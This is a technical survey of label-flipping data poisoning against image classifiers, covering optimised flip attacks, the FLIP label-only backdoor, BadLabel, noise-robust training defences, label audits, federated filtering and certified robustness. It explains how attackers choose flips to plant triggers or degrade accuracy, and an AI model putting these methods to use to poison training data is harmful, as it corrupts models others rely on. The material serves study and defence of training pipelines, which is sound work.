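Suppose that three images have inner products of −5, 4 and 1, and labels of 0, 1 and 1. Flipping their labels would lower the sum by 5, 4 and 1 respectively, so an attacker who can flip only one label chooses the first. Flipping an image with an inner product of −6 that already has the label 1 wouldn't help, because it would raise the sum. Unlike ALFA, this rule doesn't depend on how confident the model is about each image, because that part of the gradient is the same whichever label the image has.

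El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that the choice is optimal at each epoch, though not over a whole training run. Their printed algorithm differs slightly from the rule in their text because it sorts the examples by s_i rather than by its absolute value, which leaves large positive values until last. If the experiments used that version, a corrected one might do more damage.

#### The measured damage

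In the two-class experiments, models were trained to tell zeros from ones in MNIST and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. Each run lasted 200 epochs, and the results are averages of six runs. Flipping 0.1% of the labels per epoch lowered accuracy by about 6%. Flipping up to 25% was enough to keep the model at chance level, and some models did worse than chance.

Such a small number of flips can matter partly because, once the model has learned a class, a wrong label changes the parameters more than a correct one. When the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, one flip can offset about 99 correct labels on similar images. Random flips have effects just as large individually, but these partly cancel, while the attacker's flips all work against the correct update.

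Choosing again at every epoch also lets the attacker mislabel more images with the same budget. No more than 0.1% of the labels are wrong at any one time, but over 200 epochs up to 20% of the images could have a wrong label at some point. A malicious participant in federated learning could change the flips at every epoch if they could see the current model and enough of the data, but an annotator who hands over a finished set of labels could not.

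With ten classes, the same method picks both the image and its new label. It computes how far each possible label for each image would turn the update away from Δ, and makes the most damaging changes first. A 5% budget lowered overall accuracy by 10% to 19% in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The experiment had no random-flip baseline. Flipping 5% of MNIST labels at random lowered the accuracy of Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression by 2.4 points, which suggests that selection and repeated choice together increased the damage at least about fourfold. But the two experiments used different training sets and procedures. Accuracy under attack also varied more between runs with ten classes than with two. The standard deviation with ten classes reached about 10 points, so those figures are imprecise.

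#### Does the share of wrong labels matter more than the pattern?

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tested what they call a targeted attack, which steers the model towards parameters chosen in advance. It changes only the direction Δ in the method. In the two-class tests, the chosen parameters came from a model trained with the two labels swapped. In the ten-class tests, they came from a model trained with every label moved to the next class, which is paired flipping at a rate of 100%. The attack's flips did not have to follow that pattern.

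In the two-class tests, this attack did about as much harm as the untargeted one when the attacker had access to less than about 20% of the data. With more access, the untargeted attack was stronger, and the difference in accuracy reached about 0.2. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi consider this too small to matter much in practice. They conclude that developers should worry mainly about how many labels are corrupted, and less about the pattern of the flips.

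Accuracy fell steadily as the attacker gained access or budget, and two attackers with different aims did similar damage when their access was limited. A developer who expects a skilled attacker of this kind should therefore first ask how many labels the attacker could change.

The experiment does not support the broader claim about patterns, however, because neither attack flips labels at random. Both rank the examples by inner products, and both aim at a badly damaged model. The main comparison also has only two classes, so it cannot distinguish paired from random flipping. A difference of 0.2 is 20 percentage points of accuracy, or two-fifths of the 50 points a perfect two-class model can lose before it is no better than guessing.

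Another of their results suggests that the choice of images does matter. For the same overall budget, an attacker did more damage when they could reach many examples and flip a small share of them than when they could reach only a few and flip them all. With a 5% budget, an attacker who can reach half the data can pick the most damaging tenth of those examples, while one who can reach only 5% can't choose which examples to use.

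Even in this comparison, the number of flips varies. An attacker who can flip every label in a small set leaves labels that already suit the attack unchanged, and so makes fewer flips than the budget allows. Some of the advantage of wider access could therefore come from making more flips rather than better ones. A run with the same number of random flips would have separated the two effects.

### Simple flips and optimised poisoning

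Fixed-rule flips can do almost no harm to a neural network. Lu and colleagues compared them with total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), an optimised attack in which a second network generates altered copies of training images but keeps their correct labels. TGDA adjusts the images to raise the attacked network's loss on held-out data, taking into account how training on them will change that network.

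The label-flip attack used a form of paired flipping that gave each image of class y the label 10 − y, with no selection of images. Both attacks left the clean examples in place and added bad examples equal to 3% of the training set, about 1,260 on MNIST and 1,050 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the loss of overall accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poisoning | Label flips | TGDA |
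|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual network | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

On the residual network, the optimised attack did about 35 times as much damage as the label flips, but on logistic regression it did less than twice as much. This fits Khan and Abusaqer's finding that scattered wrong labels hurt linear models more than a random forest, although a loss of 1.5 points is small.

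TGDA both optimises its examples and alters the images, so the comparison shows that flips made by a fixed rule are weak, but not that well-chosen flips would be. The flips were also weaker than they could have been, because they removed no correct labels and the rule as written leaves a 5 as a 5 and sends 0 to a class that does not exist. However, they took almost no computing time, while TGDA took 75 hours for the convolutional network on MNIST and 162 hours for the residual network, even with eight graphics processors.

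Lu and colleagues report that adding as many flipped examples as there were clean ones lowered accuracy by only 0.1% and 0.07% on two MNIST networks, which is hard to explain. If every image appeared once with its correct label and once with a fixed wrong label, the data would support both labels equally, and accuracy should fall to around half. The test may have spread the wrong labels over several classes, which could explain the small drop. Until that is known, the result is not safe evidence that networks can withstand 50% paired flips.

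### Teaching a trigger with labels alone

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels and tries to leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. It provides the clearest evidence of how much the choice of images to mislabel matters. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants the network to recognise ordinary trucks correctly but to call a truck a deer whenever faint stripes cover the photograph, even though no training image contains the stripes.

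An ordinary backdoor attack adds the trigger to some training images and relabels them, so the network learns to associate the trigger with the new class. FLIP looks for wrong labels on unaltered images that would change the network's parameters in nearly the same way. It first trains "expert" networks on data with an ordinary backdoor and saves their parameters at many points during training.

Let θ_k be one of these saved sets of parameters. FLIP takes one training step on a batch that includes striped trucks labelled "deer", which gives θ_(k+1). It takes another step from the same starting point on the same batch without the stripes, using adjustable labels, which gives φ_(k+1). It then adjusts the labels to reduce

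‖θ_(k+1) − φ_(k+1)‖² / ‖θ_(k+1) − θ_k‖²

The ratio is zero if the labels alone reproduce the backdoor's effect on that step, and one if the second step does not change the parameters.

The adjusted labels divide each image among several classes, which an annotator normally can't do. FLIP therefore scores each image by subtracting the strength of its correct label from the strength of its strongest wrong one. The attacker then changes the label of each of the highest-scoring images to its strongest wrong label. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attack could take as little as an hour on one graphics processor.

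#### FLIP compared with random flips

The experiments include the control that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments lack, in which the attacker relabels randomly chosen trucks as deer. The table gives results as percentages for a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten training runs. "Striped trucks called deer" is the share of test trucks with the trigger that the network classifies as deer.

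| Share of labels flipped | FLIP: overall accuracy | FLIP: striped trucks called deer | Random trucks: overall accuracy | Random trucks: striped trucks called deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.38 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 1% (500 labels) | 91.73 | 87.2 | 91.71 | 7.7 |
| 2% (1,000 labels) | 90.68 | 99.4 | 90.95 | 16.2 |
| 3% (1,500 labels) | 89.87 | 99.8 | 90.04 | 23.0 |
| 5% (2,500 labels) | – | – | 87.64 | 42.9 |
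| 10% (5,000 labels) | – | – | 82.97 | 94.9 |

With 2% of labels flipped, FLIP made the network classify 99.4% of trucks with the stripe trigger as deer, compared with 16.2% for random flips. Both attacks lowered overall accuracy by similar amounts, 1.7 points for FLIP and 1.4 for random flips. At 3%, the reductions were 2.5 and 2.3 points. Choosing which labels to flip made almost no difference to overall accuracy in this experiment because FLIP did not choose them to lower it.

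The network probably learned nothing about the stripes from the random flips. Flipping 1,500 of the 5,000 trucks mislabels 30% of the class, and a network that had memorised those labels would classify about 30% of trucks as deer with or without a trigger. The measured rate was somewhat lower, at 23.0%, and the figures at the other flip rates are also below the share of trucks mislabelled. At the 10% flip rate the attacker has relabelled every truck, so the 94.9% success rate shows only that the network no longer recognises trucks. Overall accuracy fell by 9.4 points, close to the largest drop that losing one class can cause.

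This cannot explain FLIP's 99.8% at the 3% budget. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so even if the whole loss came from trucks, their recall fell by only about 25 points. The network must still have recognised most trucks without stripes, even though it called nearly all the striped ones deer.

The control only roughly matches FLIP's class pattern. All 1,500 of the control's flips turned trucks into deer, whereas FLIP scores the whole training set and can flip each image to its own strongest wrong class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* found that 1,297 of FLIP's 1,500 flips were on trucks and 1,209 had the new label "deer", so between about 1,000 and 1,200 turned trucks into deer. FLIP had the higher success rate despite making fewer truck-to-deer flips, so the class pattern is unlikely to explain its advantage.

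#### What makes an image worth flipping

FLIP seems to find images whose wrong labels have the right combined effect on the parameters, even if no single image resembles the trigger. To test whether it simply picks trucks that already look slightly striped, Jha and colleagues flipped the trucks whose pixels had the largest inner product with the trigger. With 3% of labels flipped, the network called 32.0% of striped trucks deer, compared with 23.0% when the flipped trucks were chosen at random and 99.8% when FLIP chose them. The attack was also much weaker when they used FLIP's scores but flipped random or low-scoring images instead of the highest-scoring ones.

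The attack's success also depends on the trigger. With the Turner trigger, which puts black-and-white patches in the four corners, FLIP succeeded 99.5% of the time when 2% of labels were flipped and 99.9% when 3% were. With a trigger that alters three pixels, it succeeded 21.2% of the time at 2% and 29.9% at 3%. The 29.9% is close to the within-class flip rate for 1,500 trucks, so the network may have learned little about the three pixels from these flips.

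Larger networks were harder to attack with the striped trigger. With 3% of labels flipped, the attack succeeded 82.4% of the time on an 18-layer residual network, which has more parameters than the 32-layer one, and 69.5% of the time on VGG-19, an older and much larger design. Labels designed for the 32-layer network succeeded 98.0% of the time on the 18-layer one, better than labels designed for the 18-layer network itself, so the attacker did not need to know the victim's exact network. When the victim trained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer, the success rate dropped to about 40%.

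#### The 2026 reproduction

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* also reports reproducing the 3% attack on the 32-layer network. With the striped trigger, the network classified 99.7% of striped trucks as deer, averaged over three training runs, compared with the published 99.8%. Overall accuracy was 89.5%, about 3 points lower than when the same network was trained on clean labels.

For trucks and deer, the reproduction used labels released by Jha and colleagues, so it tested their effect but not how they were generated. It generated its own labels for three other pairs of classes. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time from automobile to truck, 94.7% from dog to cat and 94.4% from cat to dog. A network trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of striped dogs as cats, so ordinary confusion between the classes explains little of the dog-to-cat result. The method therefore works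 beyond the original pair, though these tests covered only one dataset, one network and one trigger.

The result for the Turner trigger did not reproduce. The trigger's success rate was 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%, although overall accuracy was almost identical at 89.94% and 89.91%. The test was a single run with a patch in one corner. Jha and colleagues used patches in all four corners so that the trigger would survive random cropping during training. The failure may only mean that one patch is too weak a trigger, and checking the original result would require a repeat with all four patches.

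## How defences built for random noise fare against patterned flips

Researchers often use simulated noise to test methods that train on wrong labels or remove them. Most of these methods rely on some regularity in the wrong labels, such as a higher loss or a mismatch with the labels of similar images. Chosen flips may lack the regularities that random flips have, so a defence that copes well with 40% random flips can fail against 40% chosen ones, and sometimes does worse than no defence.

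### Correction with a transition matrix

A developer who knows the transition matrix can train the network to predict the labels that the flipping would produce. If the network gives an image the probabilities p_i for the true classes, then

Pr(training label is j) = Σ_i p_i · T_ij

and the loss compares these probabilities with the label in the data. Suppose 60% of dogs have the label "cat" and every cat keeps its own label. In a plain vote "cat" wins among dogs. With the correct matrix, a network that is certain it sees a dog predicts 40% "dog" and 60% "cat", which is exactly the mix in the data, so training rewards the right answer. A known matrix can therefore overcome the 50% limit.

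The developer usually has to estimate the matrix from the corrupted labels, so the limit applies again in some cases. If 60% of dogs become "cat" and 60% of cats become "dog", the data look exactly as if the two classes had swapped names and only 40% of labels were wrong. The developer cannot tell the two cases apart from these data alone.

The correction also uses the same matrix for every image in a class. Suppose poodles make up a tenth of the dogs and an annotator labels all of them "cat". The matrix then gives every dog a 10% chance of being labelled "cat", but for poodles the chance is 100%. The network fits the poodles' labels best by classifying poodles as cats, and the correction doesn't prevent this.

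Zhang and colleagues tested T-Revision, which estimates a matrix of the rates at which each class is mislabelled as another and adjusts it during training. On CIFAR-10 with a nominal 40% flip rate, it raised final accuracy over ordinary training by 21.8 points with random flips and by 12.4 points with paired flips in five classes. It lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when flips were concentrated near the class boundaries, and by 0.7 points with BadLabel, their own selected flips. In these tests, the correction helped only with noise that a matrix describes well, where flips depend on the class rather than the individual image.

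### Selection of low-loss examples

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, so early in training, wrongly labelled examples tend to have a high loss. DivideMix uses this difference. It trains two networks for a few epochs in the ordinary way, computes the loss on every training example, and fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses. The fit gives each example a probability of belonging to the low-loss group. DivideMix keeps the labels of examples whose probability is above a chosen threshold, and discards the other labels but keeps their images.

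DivideMix then trains on both groups with MixMatch, a method that guesses labels for unlabelled images and encourages consistent predictions across altered copies of the same image. Each network divides the data for the other, which makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DivideMix ended at 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% random flips, compared with 64.8% for ordinary training.

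The gap in loss between wrong and correct labels depends on the pattern of flips. Suppose 40% of dog photographs have wrong labels, scattered among them, and the network gives every dog photograph class probabilities equal to the shares of each label. A correct label then has a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51. If the flips are random over nine wrong classes, each wrong label has a probability of about 0.044 and a loss of 3.11. If the flips are paired, the single wrong label has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.92. The gap shrinks from 2.60 to 0.41, although the same number of labels is wrong. When paired flips affect more than half of the dog photographs, the wrong labels have a lower loss than the correct ones.

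*Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) attributes the poor results of many methods under asymmetric noise to the small losses that wrong labels produce. In its CIFAR-100 comparison, at a nominal noise rate of 40%, generalised cross-entropy, a loss function that gives less weight to labels with a low predicted probability, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 61.8% with random flips but only from 42.7% to 47.2% with asymmetric ones. However, SELC, which gradually replaces the given labels with the network's averaged predictions, was slightly more accurate with asymmetric flips (70.8%) than with random ones (68.5%).

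Ordinary ambiguity can also make wrong labels hard to detect. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses damaged images, such as blurred ones, to generate uncertain labels. When a wrong label is plausible for the damaged image, the network fits it as easily as a correct one, so the losses for wrong and correct labels merge.

### BadLabel

Zhang and colleagues designed BadLabel to test methods like DivideMix against flipped labels whose losses resemble those of correct labels. They train a network on correct labels for 120 epochs and keep a score for every possible label of every image. A label's score falls most when the network repeatedly gives that label a very low probability. They then select the images with the lowest scores, up to the chosen flip rate, and change each image's label to its lowest-scoring one.

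Patterned flips tend to fall on clear examples, far from the class boundaries, and form clusters, whereas random flips are scattered through each class. Flips near a boundary may shift it without ruining the rest of the class.

With 40% BadLabel flips on CIFAR-10, the network fitted the wrong labels first. By the fifth epoch they tended to have lower losses than the correct labels, and by the tenth the two groups were nearly indistinguishable. The method picks labels to which a network trained on correct data assigns very low probability, but a new network has not yet learned what a dog is, so it can easily learn a wrong label shared by many clear, similar photographs.

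The table gives the average percent accuracy over the last ten epochs at a nominal flip rate of 40%. "Five-class" means paired flips in five classes, which change only about 20% of all labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test this pattern on CIFAR-100. The last row is their repaired method.

| Method | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: five-class | CIFAR-10: near boundaries | CIFAR-10: BadLabel | CIFAR-100: random | CIFAR-100: near boundaries | CIFAR-100: BadLabel |
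|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.8 | 77.0 | 74.1 | 55.7 | 46.3 | 62.3 | 34.9 |
| Co-teaching | 84.7 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 57.3 | 25.7 |
| T-Revision | 86.6 | 89.4 | 69.2 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 62.4 | 38.4 |
| RoG | 74.8 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| DivideMix | 94.7 | 93.5 | 82.9 | 57.7 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 40.9 |
| AdaCorr | 86.8 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 33.9 |
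| Peer Loss | 86.9 | 81.2 | 74.4 | 53.7 | 43.6 | 62.7 | 35.9 |
| ELR | 87.8 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 56.5 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 43.4 |
| Negative label smoothing | 84.2 | 47.2 | 82.1 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 55.7 | 33.4 |
| PGDF | 96.0 | 88.5 | 84.3 | 56.3 | 78.2 | 71.3 | 45.4 |
| ProMix | 96.9 | 96.0 | 91.0 | 44.1 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 37.2 |
| SOP | 95.5 | 93.3 | 82.9 | 61.9 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 45.2 |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.7 | 84.0 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 45.3 |

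On CIFAR-10, all eleven existing methods beat ordinary training when the flips were random, but six of them did worse than ordinary training with BadLabel. The reversal was larger at a 60% flip rate, where DivideMix ended at 94.6% accuracy with random flips but 16.2% with BadLabel, compared with 35.7% for ordinary training. DivideMix probably did worse than no defence because it keeps many wrong labels and discards correct ones when the wrong labels have the lower losses.

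Stopping early does not help much either. At BadLabel rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, even the best epoch of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached only 76.8%, 58.8%, 39.6% and 17.8% accuracy. These figures are close to one minus the flip rate, as Drory and colleagues also found when they relabelled whole clusters of similar images. With random flips, the best epochs were 8 to 30 points higher.

#### How general the result is

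Zhang and colleagues conclude that BadLabel degrades every method by a large margin, but their results include exceptions. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels flipped, ProMix reached 94.6% accuracy under BadLabel and 97.3% under random flips. RoG fits a simple statistical model of each class to a trained network's features. On CIFAR-100, it did better under BadLabel than under random flips at a 20% rate, and only 2 points worse at 40%. At 60%, its accuracy under BadLabel fell to 25.7%, about half its accuracy under random flips.

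Flips near the boundaries can do substantial harm. On MNIST, with 40% of labels flipped, ordinary training reached a best-epoch accuracy of 97.5% with random flips, 77.1% with boundary flips and 74.4% with BadLabel, so the two image-dependent patterns differed little on this dataset.

The experiments also don't show how much of BadLabel's effect comes from its choice of images. BadLabel differs from the other noise types both in which images it mislabels and in its transition matrix. A control with the same matrix but randomly chosen images in each class would separate the two effects. Without that control, the best evidence that clusters cause most of the damage is that test accuracy is close to one minus the flip rate.

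*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compared PMD noise, which falls mainly near class boundaries, with cluster-based noise. On CIFAR-10, the tested methods were 4.5 to 9.0 percentage points less accurate with cluster-based noise than with PMD noise at a 35% noise rate, and 13.9 to 30.1 points less accurate at 70%.

#### The repaired method

After a few epochs, BadLabel's wrong labels have low losses, but these losses are fragile. Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong labels reacted more strongly than the correct ones when they shifted every label a little in the direction that raises its loss fastest:

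shifted labels = given labels + λ · (gradient of the loss with respect to the labels)

After the shift, the wrong labels had higher losses than the correct ones. Robust DivideMix uses this difference to pick a small starting set of mostly correct labels. It then trains much as DivideMix does, but divides the data again only if its statistical model of the losses settles quickly, which suggests that the losses form two distinct groups. Otherwise it keeps the previous division.

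On CIFAR-10 with BadLabel, Robust DivideMix raised final accuracy from 57.7% to 86.0% at a 40% noise rate and from 16.2% to 73.3% at 60%. On CIFAR-100 at 40%, it gained only about 4 points, and RoG did better. Robust DivideMix was less accurate than DivideMix on some other patterns, by 9.5 points with paired flips in five classes at a nominal 40% and by about 21 points with 80% random flips. The two methods were about equally accurate, at 92.7% and 92.6%, on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators supplied the labels and about 40% are wrong.

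These results also depend on the choice of λ. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 for the conventional noise types on CIFAR-10 and between 0.5 and 1.0 for BadLabel, depending on the flip rate. With 40% BadLabel, a λ of 0.8 gave the 86.0% in the table, but 0.2 gave 70.1% and 1.0 gave 73.7%. A defender who does not know the pattern and rate of the flips could easily choose a poor λ, so they would probably get less than 86.0%.

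### Audits that compare similar images

A defender can also check labels before training by comparing each image with similar ones. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tests a simple check that scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. A high score suggests that the image's own label may be wrong.

A check that compares each image's label with those of its neighbours relies on the correct label being the most common one around every image. If 40% of dogs have random wrong labels, the label of a dog marked "cat" differs on average from about 96% of its neighbours' labels, while a correctly labelled dog's differs from 40%. With paired flips, where every mislabelled dog is marked "cat", the wrong label differs from only 60%. If every poodle is labelled "cat", a poodle's label matches those of all its neighbours, so its disagreement score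 is zero.

#### Why the features matter

The experiments used FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, to flip 1,500 of CIFAR-10's training labels, or 3%. Plain class flipping might give different results.

The study measures detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked image with a flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly picked image with an unflipped label, with ties counting as half. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

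For flips from dog to cat, the neighbour check scored 0.546 when it compared images using features from the network trained on the poisoned labels. On the same flips and by the same measure, it scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained without labels, which the defender leaves unchanged.

The low score came from fitting the wrong labels, not from a small network's inability to learn good features on CIFAR-10. When the same network was trained on correct labels, the check scored 0.995. To fit a dog mislabelled as a cat, the network has to give it features like those of cats, so the dog then has cats for neighbours.

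The poisoned network's losses identified flipped labels slightly better than its features did, but filtering by loss would still discard a lot of good data. Deleting the images with the highest losses until 90% of the flips were gone would also remove 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack.

DINOv2's advantage does not extend to checks that ignore the labels. Activation clustering, which looks for two distinct groups among images that share a label, scored 0.903 on the dog-to-cat flips with the poisoned network's features and only 0.122 with DINOv2's. The poisoned network's features separated the flipped images from the rest because that network had learned the trigger, which DINOv2 had not.

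#### Better detection and safer models

After an audit, the defender deletes the suspicious images and trains a new network. The table compares three checks on the dog-to-cat attack. Each check uses DINOv2 features, and 2,728 images are deleted in each case. The class-average check compares an image's features with the average for each class, calculated after leaving out the members furthest from the average. Confident Learning is the method behind CleanLab, which Oyen and colleagues used to remove suspicious labels.

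| Check | AUROC | Overall accuracy after retraining | Triggered dogs called cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour check | 0.967 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Class-average check | 0.951 | 92.0% | 25.7% |

The class-average check had the lowest AUROC, but deleting the examples it flagged gave by far the safest network. Even so, it left a good part of the attack in place. For comparison, the network classified 94.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats when nothing was deleted, and 6.1% when it was trained on correct labels.

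AUROC is misleading here because it averages over the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the images at the top. With an AUROC of 0.967, a flipped image ranks on average below about 3.3% of the 48,500 unflipped images, or about 1,600, which is more than the total number of flips. So even when a check has a high AUROC, most of the images it deletes may be correctly labelled.

The class-average check did much better on the truck-to-deer attack. After it deleted 2,981 images, the retrained network classified only 0.2% of triggered trucks as deer, and its overall accuracy was 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a network trained on correct labels. Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE, a defence that searches the poisoned network's features, for use against FLIP. It reduced the rate to 1.0% but deleted 10,000 images. In the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE deleted the same number of images, but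 the rate was still 51.3%.

The easier pair also has the least overlap between its classes. A truck labelled "deer" stands out more than a cat-like dog labelled "cat". On each of the three harder pairs, about a quarter of triggered images still got the attacker's label after the class-average audit. An attacker who knows which audit the defender will use can make it much less effective.

The results may also overstate how well DINOv2 would work on other kinds of images. Its training pictures came from the web and resemble those in CIFAR-10, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on its features reaches 96.3% accuracy. The features might not group medical scans or satellite images by class as clearly, and the study did not test either.

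### Filtering updates in federated learning

A federated server has no access to the labels, so it has to screen participants by their updates. One approach replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. The median takes the middle value of each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum picks the update closest to most of the others. Another approach groups similar updates and rejects the smaller group.

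These defences work only if most participants are honest and the honest updates resemble each other. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) points out that robust averaging gets worse as the share of attackers grows, and that Krum and the trimmed mean require the defender to specify the number of attackers in advance. A malicious update may also point in nearly the same direction as an honest one. The defence proposed in *FLAegis* simplifies the updates to make differences stand out, but it also relies on an honest majority because it flags the smaller group as malicious.

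Source-to-target flips make both conditions harder to meet. An attacker who relabels only dogs trains normally on every other class, so much of their update can resemble an honest participant's. If few participants have dog photographs, attackers who make up a small minority of participants can control most of the dog labels. An honest participant with unusual photographs may also send an update that looks suspicious.

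*GShield* tries to learn what honest updates look like. In the first rounds, the server compares the participants' last-layer gradients, divides them into two groups and treats the larger one as honest. It records the average similarity μ within that group and the standard deviation σ. Later it rejects a participant whose similarity score s is too far from the average, as measured by

|s − μ| / σ

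The experiments had 50 participants with uneven data, and half of the participants took part in each round. The table gives the source class's recall, in percent, when a quarter of all participants were malicious and the attack began after five rounds. CIC-Darknet2020 contains records of network traffic, and FLAME is an earlier defence that filters out unusual updates.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIC-Darknet2020 |
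|---|---|---|
| Krum | 80.5 | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 88.8 | 0.2 |
| Median | 83.5 | 0.0 |
| FLAME | 85.0 | 0.2 |
| GShield | 92.3 | 76.8 |

On the traffic data, the four older defences failed almost completely on the source class. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were still between 0.70 and 0.72.

The comparison has weaknesses. GShield needs its first rounds to be free of attackers, because attackers who joined at the start could influence what the server treats as normal behaviour. On the traffic data, source recall under Krum rose from 36% to 60% when the share of attackers doubled from 5% to 10%, so something other than the number of attackers strongly affected the results. The reported improvement of about 412% on Fashion-MNIST with a quarter of participants malicious does not match the recalls in the table. The image and traffic comparisons lack a random-flip condition,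 so they can't show whether these defences handle random flips any better.

### Certificates that cover every pattern

A certificate proves that a model's answer for a particular test image would stay the same if an attacker changed any r training labels, regardless of their pattern.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such a guarantee by adding random flips of their own. Imagine training a two-class model many times, each time flipping every label with probability q, and letting the trained models vote on a test image. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, no attacker can change the winner with r flips as long as

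r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))]

Each label the attacker changes alters the mix of training sets in the vote only slightly, because the random flips already produce both versions of that label. A large enough majority therefore survives. With q = 0.12, a 99% majority guarantees the answer against one flip, and a 99.9999% majority guarantees it against four. To guarantee it against 175 flips, the losing class's share of the vote would have to be about 10⁻²³¹.

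No one could measure such a small share by training models and counting votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a linear classifier on fixed features, which lets them calculate a bound on the share without sampling. They warn that learning the features from poisoned labels could degrade performance, and for CIFAR-10 they use features learned without labels. The 2026 audit study found the same weakness in features learned from flipped labels.

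On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labelled half of the test images with a guarantee that flipping up to 175 training labels, or 0.35% of them, would not change its answer. This share stayed above the 10% expected from guessing for up to 427 flips. The protection lowers accuracy even without an attack. On the task of telling ones from sevens in MNIST, the protected classifier was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an unprotected one.

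Their clearest comparison with an attack used 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Flipping at most 23 training labels, chosen separately for each test image, could change an unprotected model's answer on more than 99% of the test images. On 81.3% of the test images, the protected classifier's answer was correct and guaranteed not to change under up to 23 flips.

These guarantees are conservative for two reasons. They cover an attacker who can choose a different set of flips for each test image, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. They also have to hold for the most damaging pattern of flips, and networks can tolerate far more random flips than that.

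#### Certificates since 2025

More recent work tries to guarantee safety against more flips or to cover other kinds of model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies ensembles in which each classifier trains on a separate part of the data. Suppose 60 of 101 classifiers predict "dog" and 41 predict "cat". An attacker must change ten "dog" predictions to "cat" for "cat" to win. If one flip might be enough to change a classifier's prediction, the ensemble is guaranteed safe against only nine flips. If each classifier needs at least three flips to change from "dog" to "cat", the attacker needs at least 30. The paper calculates how many flips would change each classifier's prediction to each other class, and uses these numbers to strengthen the ensemble's guarantee.

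Other work covers graph neural networks, which classify connected items such as papers that cite each other. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), a 2025 certificate could handle only 100 to 200 training labels. A 2026 extension handled more, but it lowered accuracy on clean data and held only for infinitely wide networks. The paper reports that its own certificate for label flips works on large graphs such as ogbn-arxiv, a network of scientific papers.

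*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies models against attackers who can alter images as well as labels. For MNIST ones and sevens, it reports some certified predictions with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned, using heavy noise on both images and labels. With 2% poisoned, it reports more than 45% certified accuracy, while an older method, RAB, gave no useful guarantees beyond 0.5%. However, a classifier that always gave the same answer would have about 50% certified accuracy on these two digits, however much of the training set was poisoned.

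## How robustness to label flipping should be tested

To test robustness to label flipping, researchers train the same kind of model on correct labels and on several corrupted copies of those labels, then compare the results. Many flip labels at random and report one overall accuracy for each flip rate, which would miss much of the harm from concentrated or deliberately chosen flips. A more informative test varies the pattern of flips but keeps their number constant, and reports results for every class.

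### The same number of flips in every pattern

Suppose the tester can change 2,500 labels in CIFAR-10, or 5% of the training set. The table gives six ways of using them.

| Pattern | Which labels change | Within-class flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 250 per class, each to a random wrong class | 5% in every class |
| Paired, scattered | 250 random images per class, all to one fixed wrong class | 5% in every class |
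| Paired, clustered | 250 similar images per class, to the same wrong class as above | 5% in every class |
| Source-to-target | 2,500 random dogs to "cat" | 50% for dogs, 0% elsewhere |
| Selected | 2,500 images that an algorithm picks | Whatever results |
| Control for selected | Random images, with the same number of flips between each pair of classes as in the selected set | Same as selected |

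Each comparison changes one thing. Random and scattered paired flips differ only in whether the wrong labels within a class are the same. The two paired sets have the same transition matrix, so any difference in their effects comes from which images have wrong labels. Source-to-target flips add the effect of putting the whole budget into one class. The control separates an algorithm's choice of images from its choice of classes, which the published tests of BadLabel did not do.

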